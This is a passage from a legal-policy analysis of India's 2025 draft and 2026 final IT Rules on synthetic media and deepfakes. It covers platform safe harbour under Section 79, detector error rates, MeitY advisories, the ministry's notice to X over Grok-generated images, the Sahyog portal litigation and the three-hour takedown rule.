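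Duggal was writing about the draft rules, but on two points his description fits the final rules better. The final rules require metadata as well as a label, and they extend the toolmakers' duties to distributors. This may be luck, or he may have understood where the ministry was heading. He later praised the final rules but does not appear to have gone through the changes one by one. It is not known whether he regrets the ten per cent label or accepts the exclusion of text.

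### A cloned voice under both versions

Suppose a man with a grudge against a doctor uses an online voice-cloning service and recordings of her to make a 60-second clip in which she seems to admit to fraud. He posts it on a platform with more than five million registered users in India. Assume that the voice-cloning service and the platform are both intermediaries.

| | 2025 draft | 2026 amendment |
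|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning service | Must put an audible notice in the first 6 seconds (10% of 60) and offer no way to remove it | Must use technical measures to prevent the clip, which would deceive listeners about her voice and words |
| Uploader | Must tell the platform whether the clip is synthetic | Must do the same, after warnings about penalties and the possible disclosure of his identity |
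| Platform | Must check his answer and label the clip if it is synthetic | Must check his answer and use technical measures against the clip; a label does not make it lawful |

Even if everyone had complied, the draft rules would have let the false confession go online after a six-second notice, whereas the final rules are meant to stop it altogether.

If the doctor had approved the clip and it contained her clinic's advice on vaccination, both versions of the rules would allow it. The draft would again have required six seconds of notice, or one minute for a ten-minute recording. The final rules require a prominent audio disclosure of no set length, plus metadata.

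The man with the grudge can cut off the first six seconds, with the notice, in an audio editor, then upload the remaining 54 and declare them genuine. The cloning service has still complied with the draft's rule, because it gave him no way to remove the notice. Whether the clip is caught now depends on the platform's detector. If the detector misses it, the platform has not knowingly permitted it. A court could still ask whether the platform's checks were good enough, but under Duggal's wording the platform would already have lost its immunity by overlooking the clip.

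Under Rule 3(1)(cb), new in 2026, an intermediary must take "expeditious and appropriate action" when it becomes aware of such a violation, whether the doctor reports the clip or the platform finds it itself. The rules also provide for disclosing the user's identity to her, in accordance with applicable law. That would help her sue him, but no judge has to approve the disclosure. WITNESS fears that people will falsely claim to be victims to unmask journalists and activists.

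### Detectors that make mistakes

A senior MeitY official told Rediff (2025) that the big technology companies had assured the ministry they had the tools to deal with deepfakes. Social media executives told Rediff that the duties were easy to write but very hard to implement. One said a person without technical skills could make such content and remove its label within minutes.

The evidence supports the executives. WITNESS has tested detectors through its TRIED benchmark and through a team that checks suspected deepfakes in real cases. It found that results varied with file type and context, and that the tools missed fakes and flagged authentic footage at significant rates.

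When few uploads are synthetic, even a fairly good detector can flag more genuine clips than fakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of a million clips are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine clips, so about five out of every six flags are wrong. A false "AI-generated" label on a genuine video of police violence gives the police an excuse to dismiss it.

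The rules do little to discourage such mistakes. A platform that lets fakes through risks losing its immunity, but it faces no liability for wrongful removal. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* therefore predicts that platforms will remove too much. The new provisions give users no right to notice or an appeal. The final text describes the verification measures as "reasonable and proportionate", which gives a careful platform a defence, though Kumar expects litigation over what "reasonable" means.

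Duggal's three duties work better for honest users, who will answer the question truthfully and leave the labels alone. Against a user with a grudge, the duties depend on detectors more reliable than those WITNESS tested. Marking content when a tool creates it would reduce that dependence. BSA, a software industry group, wants AI developers to do this, and WITNESS would also put the duty on model providers. The IT Rules can require it only of intermediaries, and many AI developers may not qualify as intermediaries.

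### Whether detection creates knowledge

The duty to detect may also change what a platform is taken to know. The risk arises when a detector works, say by giving the doctor's clip a 70 per cent chance of being synthetic, and the platform publishes the clip without a label. A claimant would then have a record of the warning. Governance Now's *Safe harbour under siege after AI content rules* argues instead that once a company installs detection tools, the law in effect presumes that it knows about every fake they miss. This is mistaken, because a platform learns nothing when its detector misses a clip, and such a presumption would leave the word "knowingly" without meaning.

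A platform can know that a clip is synthetic without knowing whether it is unlawful. The draft's large-platform rule mostly required platforms to identify synthetic content, which software can at least estimate. The 2026 amendment requires them to prevent unlawful content, but detection software cannot determine whether the doctor approved the clip or whether she really committed fraud. Bar and Bench's *Deepfakes, due diligence and the new compliance burden* treats this requirement as a departure from *Shreya Singhal*.

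The ruling does not strictly forbid the new duty. The court interpreted "actual knowledge" in Section 79(3)(b), whereas MeitY's rule works through the separate due-diligence condition in Section 79(2)(c). But if a platform can lose its immunity under Section 79(2)(c) for ignoring the doctor's complaint, it gains little from the court's holding that her complaint does not give it actual knowledge under Section 79(3)(b). Duggal's columns do not mention the case, although it is the strongest authority against the vigilance he recommends.

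### Rule 2(1B) and the parent Act

Section 79(2)(b) protects companies that do not interfere with content, but the rules now require them to intervene. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law school's blog, argues that adding labels and permanent metadata can count as modifying the content. Nanda goes further, arguing that a platform that screens posts exercises editorial judgment and so stops being an intermediary. This confuses the definition of an intermediary with the conditions for immunity. A platform that screens posts still stores and transmits them for its users, but it may no longer meet the passive-role condition.

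Duggal praised the amendments for building "vigilance into platform design". He did not explain how a vigilant platform could remain the neutral channel that he said Section 79 had protected. His position was consistent with the one he took in 2021, when he defended Twitter's manipulated-media label as due diligence.

Under MeitY's Rule 2(1B), a platform that removes synthetic content or disables access to it in compliance with the rules does not breach Section 79(2), even if it uses automated tools (Sourav, 2026, *India Notifies 2026 IT Rules to Regulate AI and Deepfakes*). The November 2025 amendment had dropped or narrowed the older protection for voluntary removals, according to Mondaq's *Regulating deepfakes and strengthening takedown mechanisms in India*. Kumar expects Rule 2(1B) to encourage more takedowns without prior complaints.

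However, the protection for removing content or disabling access does not extend to labelling or embedding metadata, the acts the NALSAR blog objects to.

Even for removals, Rule 2(1B) cannot settle whether a platform keeps its immunity. MeitY cannot change the Act's conditions for immunity by rule, just as it cannot enlarge the Act's definition of an intermediary. If removing posts on a platform's own initiative breaches Section 79(2)(b), the rule is invalid to that extent; otherwise, it only confirms what the Act already allowed.

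Platforms have a better argument in the Act itself. Section 79(2)(c) makes immunity depend on following the government's guidelines, and Parliament can hardly have meant a platform to lose immunity under clause (b) for doing what clause (c) requires. Section 79(3)(b) also supports platforms, because it requires them to remove unlawful material after notice, which implies that they can remove content and keep their immunity. Unlike Rule 2(1B), this argument also covers labels.

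But it works only if the guidelines are valid. A court could decide that MeitY had no power to make intermediaries select and modify content, and strike down those duties. Nanda leaves the question to the courts. If the platform labelled the doctor's false confession as synthetic and left it online, she could argue that the platform had modified the clip by adding the label and so lost its safe harbour.

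## What government directions can require of AI platforms

The Indian government has several ways of telling a platform what to do, and they differ in legal force.

| Instrument | Legal basis | If the platform ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | None of its own; it mostly restates the IT Rules | Nothing follows unless the platform has also broken a rule |
| Compliance notice | MeitY's allegation that the platform has broken the rules | The government can go to court, where the platform can still plead safe harbour |
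| Removal intimation | Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) | The platform risks its immunity for that content |
| Blocking order | Section 69A of the IT Act | Its officers risk up to seven years in prison and a fine |

JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains that MeitY issues blocking orders under rules made in 2009, and the broadcasting ministry issues them under the 2021 rules. Section 69A covers national security, foreign relations, public order and incitement to related offences. It does not mention obscenity or defamation, which Rule 3(1)(d) does cover, so the government could hardly use Section 69A against a false answer about the doctor in Pune.

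Duggal does not appear to have commented on any of the episodes below, so what follows about his view is inference. In his Outlook India column, he argued that voluntary standards fail because the companies most likely to cause harm feel no pressure to adopt them. In *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks*, from May 2026, he added that the rules, however minimal, should be "very, very clear". He would therefore probably find an advisory too weak, and object more strongly to a vague one. Neither statement shows whether he thinks a judge should approve a removal before it happens.

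### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

MeitY issued its deepfake advisory on 26 December 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry asked intermediaries to tell users clearly which content Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, both at registration and regularly afterwards. The ministry told Parliament that it had "directed" intermediaries to comply, though it had called the document an advisory. But most of these duties were already in the rules, so a platform that ignored them risked losing its immunity whether or not the advisory was binding.

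On 1 March 2024 MeitY went further and told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to Indian users (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). It also suggested a pop-up to warn users that the answers might be wrong, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Khaitan & Co pointed out in *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* that neither the Act nor the rules define the terms that triggered the permission requirement. The government then said it was aiming at "significant platforms", not startups, but it did not clearly define those platforms either.

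Ranjana Adhikari, a partner at IndusLaw, could not tell which legal provision MeitY was relying on for its advisory, according to a news report copied on achiverai.pages.dev. In the same report, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, conceded that the advisory was not legally binding.

MeitY replaced it on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement but keeping the request for labels warning that output may be unreliable. ELP (2024), another law firm, notes that the new version still made platforms responsible for ensuring that their AI models did not let users share unlawful content. Nachiappan sees the quick withdrawal as a sign of nimble government. This reading is generous, because any company that held back a product in those two weeks did so to meet a requirement that the minister himself called non-binding.

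The text of the Act supports the view that advisories are not binding. Section 79(2)(c) makes immunity depend on guidelines that the central government may "prescribe". The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, which the government must lay before Parliament, so a letter from the ministry does not qualify. Still, MeitY can later cite an ignored advisory as evidence that a platform knew about a problem, as it soon did with X.

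### The notice to X over Grok

On 29 December 2025 MeitY sent all intermediaries an advisory about obscene content. On 2 January 2026 it wrote to X about sexualised images of women that users had made with Grok. JurisHour reports that the ministry cited the advisory and complained that the problem had continued despite it. According to Live Law, MeitY accused X of failing in its due diligence and warned that the company could lose safe harbour.

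The ministry directed X to remove the unlawful content "without delay" and preserve the evidence, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content*. It also told X to suspend offending accounts and review Grok's technical architecture and governance, according to Northeast Herald's *India issues stern notice to X, flags Grok’s role in targeting women*. X had 72 hours to reply or ask for more time. Storyboard18 reports that the reply had to describe the safeguards around Grok, the compliance officer's role in overseeing them, and how X was meeting its duty to report offences.

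MeitY extended the deadline to 7 January. According to a report from The Hindu reposted by LexisNexis, X maintained that it was complying, but the official who described its response mentioned no specific commitment about Grok. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports that the ministry found the first reply unsatisfactory and asked for more detail on how X would prevent misuse. On 11 January, government sources told reporters that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts (LexisNexis, 2026).

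Those figures come from unnamed officials, who did not say how many of the items Grok had made. India's notice was only one source of pressure. Sinha (2026) describes regulators around the world confronting the same images that week, and Grok's image generation was restricted after the wider backlash.

As The Quint explained during the 2021 Twitter dispute, the government cannot revoke safe harbour on its own, so MeitY would have had to take X to court to carry out its threat.

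### X as host and xAI as maker

X can delete posts and accounts because it hosts them, but which images Grok will generate depends on xAI, which develops the model. The Wire reported that officials were already trying to work out whether the user, xAI or X was responsible in March 2025, after Grok gave unwelcome answers about Indian politicians. A government source told PTI at the time that X would be responsible, but said this was a "personal view" that lawyers still had to examine, according to LatestLY.

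In January 2026 MeitY treated the Grok matter as one of platform compliance. Tech Policy Press criticised the ministry for relying almost entirely on the intermediary rules and not separately investigating Grok as an AI system.

A duty imposed on X as a host does not by itself bind xAI. The IT Rules apply to an intermediary's own service, and Rule 3(3), which covers intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content, took effect only on 20 February. X may now have duties under that rule because it offers Grok to its users. But if someone makes an image in Grok's own app and emails it to a friend, X has nothing to remove. MeitY would then have to show that xAI is itself an intermediary. If it is not, threatening to withdraw its safe harbour would have no effect because it has none, though it could still be prosecuted or sued.

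Common ownership made this less of a problem in practice, since X could promise changes to a product made within the same group. Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, instead put the responsibility on users, saying that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This may be a sound rule for users, but it does not settle what xAI owes the woman in the picture.

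### X Corp v. Union of India

X was more combative about removal intimations. In 2025, after the Ministry of Railways ordered it to take down posts about a stampede at New Delhi Railway Station, X challenged the Sahyog portal in the Karnataka High Court (Newslaundry, *HC dismisses X plea challenging govt portal over takedown orders*, 2025). Officials use this online portal to send such orders to platforms.

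X argued that the government can order removals only under Section 69A, which requires written reasons. The 2009 rules also require a review committee and normally a hearing. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the Section 79 route as simpler and faster, but without hearings, independent committee review or public disclosure. According to SFLC.in, the government defended Sahyog as a tool for cooperating with platforms against unlawful content.

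Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. Bose (2025) reports in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* that he warned against transplanting American free speech law into India and against relying too heavily on *Shreya Singhal*. In his view, that ruling concerned the 2011 rules, which the 2021 rules have replaced. This reasoning is the weakest part of the judgment, because the Supreme Court in *Shreya Singhal* also interpreted Section 79(3)(b) itself, which has not changed. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses the High Court of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

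X's argument also has a weakness, because Section 79(3)(b) expressly mentions notification by the government, and *Shreya Singhal* kept those words. If every notification had to follow a Section 69A order, the government could not notify a platform about obscene or defamatory material, although both fall within Article 19(2). X's stronger point is that officials have little reason to follow Section 69A's safeguards when they can get the same post removed without them. A court could address both concerns by allowing the government to use Section 79(3)(b) but requiring similar safeguards.

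In its appeal, X denied that it intends to defy Indian law and said it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received between January and June 2025, or 91.49 per cent (LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*). That compliance rate does not establish that the requests were lawful. On 10 March 2026, the High Court asked the government for its response, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026). No decision on the appeal has been reported.

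In the Delhi High Court case over Rana Ayyub's posts, the government argued that X's failure to act on a removal request was a breach of due diligence, according to a submission quoted by ThePrint. By itself, ignoring such a request would remove X's protection only for the posts concerned, but a due-diligence breach could put its wider immunity in doubt under Rule 7.

### Three hours to remove

The February 2026 amendment cut the time for obeying a court order or government intimation from 36 hours to three, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* gives a limit of two hours for intimate images shared without consent. Under Rule 3(2)(b), the victim can trigger the two-hour limit herself by complaining to the platform. The rule also covers electronic impersonation, so the doctor in Pune could use it against a clip of her cloned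 voice, but not against a false statement in a chatbot's answer.

The case for speed is that such images spread within minutes and the harm is often irreversible. MeitY's exchange with X over Grok took nine days, a long time for a woman whose picture is circulating.

Three hours is rarely enough for a lawyer to judge whether a post is unlawful, which gives platforms another reason to remove too much. Singh (2026) reports in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that officials have used Section 79(3)(b) to restrict posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little transparency or legal recourse.

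Platforms may not have time to check who sent an order. On 31 October and 2 November 2026, X received two notices in the name of the Delhi Police asking it to remove or withhold three accounts that document online censorship, including SFLC.in's. A week later, neither the police nor the government had confirmed that the notices were genuine, according to *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026).

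Fast removal is easiest to justify when the content itself shows the wrong and the victim has complained, as with an intimate image. It is much harder to justify for posts about a railway stampede, where the ministry requesting removal is also the one being criticised. Removal orders also work poorly for chatbots. A host can delete a post, but a chatbot provider told to remove a false claim about the doctor might have to block every answer containing her name, including true ones.

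### The spring 2026 draft

CIO&Leader's *SFLC.in Urges MeitY to Withdraw Draft IT Rules Amendments* reports that MeitY released further draft amendments to the IT Rules on 30 March 2026. The amendments would make compliance with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, directions, codes of practice and standard operating procedures part of intermediaries' due diligence. A platform could then lose safe harbour solely for ignoring an advisory. If this rule had been in force in March 2024, an AI platform could have lost its immunity for launching an "unreliable" model without permission.

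SFLC.in objected that these documents have no statutory force, and that tying immunity to them would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts in advance (Tech Observer). It asked MeitY to withdraw the whole draft. Amnesty International (2026) warned that the executive could control content without prior judicial oversight, and that platforms could become "enforcement arms of the state".

The draft also has a legal weakness. If Section 79(2)(c) requires the government to prescribe guidelines by rule, a rule that obliges platforms to follow whatever the ministry later issues lets the government avoid that requirement. It is unclear whether MeitY has since notified the draft. Unless it has, the ministry's advisories are not binding.

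### The November 2026 reconsideration

Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* summarises a November 2026 Indian Express report that MeitY was considering limiting safe harbour to internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging services. If Parliament adopted that list, chatbot providers could not claim immunity. The answer to the question that the government left open in July, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, would not change this.

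Officials have raised child safety as well as the argument that platforms which rank posts are not passive. One asked Business Standard who should be responsible when an algorithm shows explicit content to a child. In *Social media users also need a safe harbour*, Sahasrabuddhe (2026) argues more broadly for revisiting safe harbour, which he traces to the era of bulletin boards. But The Indian Express also reported a less attractive motive, that some in the establishment were worried about algorithms amplifying Opposition messages over official ones.

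SFLC.in (2026) noted in a statement responding on 6 November that the talks also cover closer oversight of platforms and advance notice of product changes. Its objection to the spring draft applies more strongly here, because a platform without immunity would have even more reason to remove anything doubtful.

Officials also want to let users ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images. One official told Business Standard that most such removals now require a police complaint or a court order. Rule 3(2)(b) already lets users make these requests directly in many cases, so the government may need to enforce that rule more than write a new one.

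According to the Indian Express, one influence on the government was a Supreme Court order of 15 October in the Just Rights for Children Alliance case, but the order gives the proposal little support. The court found the loss of safe harbour too drastic for routine breaches and too weak against persistent ones. It called for proportionate penalties, including fines, with loss of safe harbour as a last resort. In 2021, by contrast, Duggal treated loss of safe harbour as the immediate result of non-compliance. If Parliament wrote the penalties to cover AI developers, a company such as xAI could be penalised even if it had never been an intermediary.
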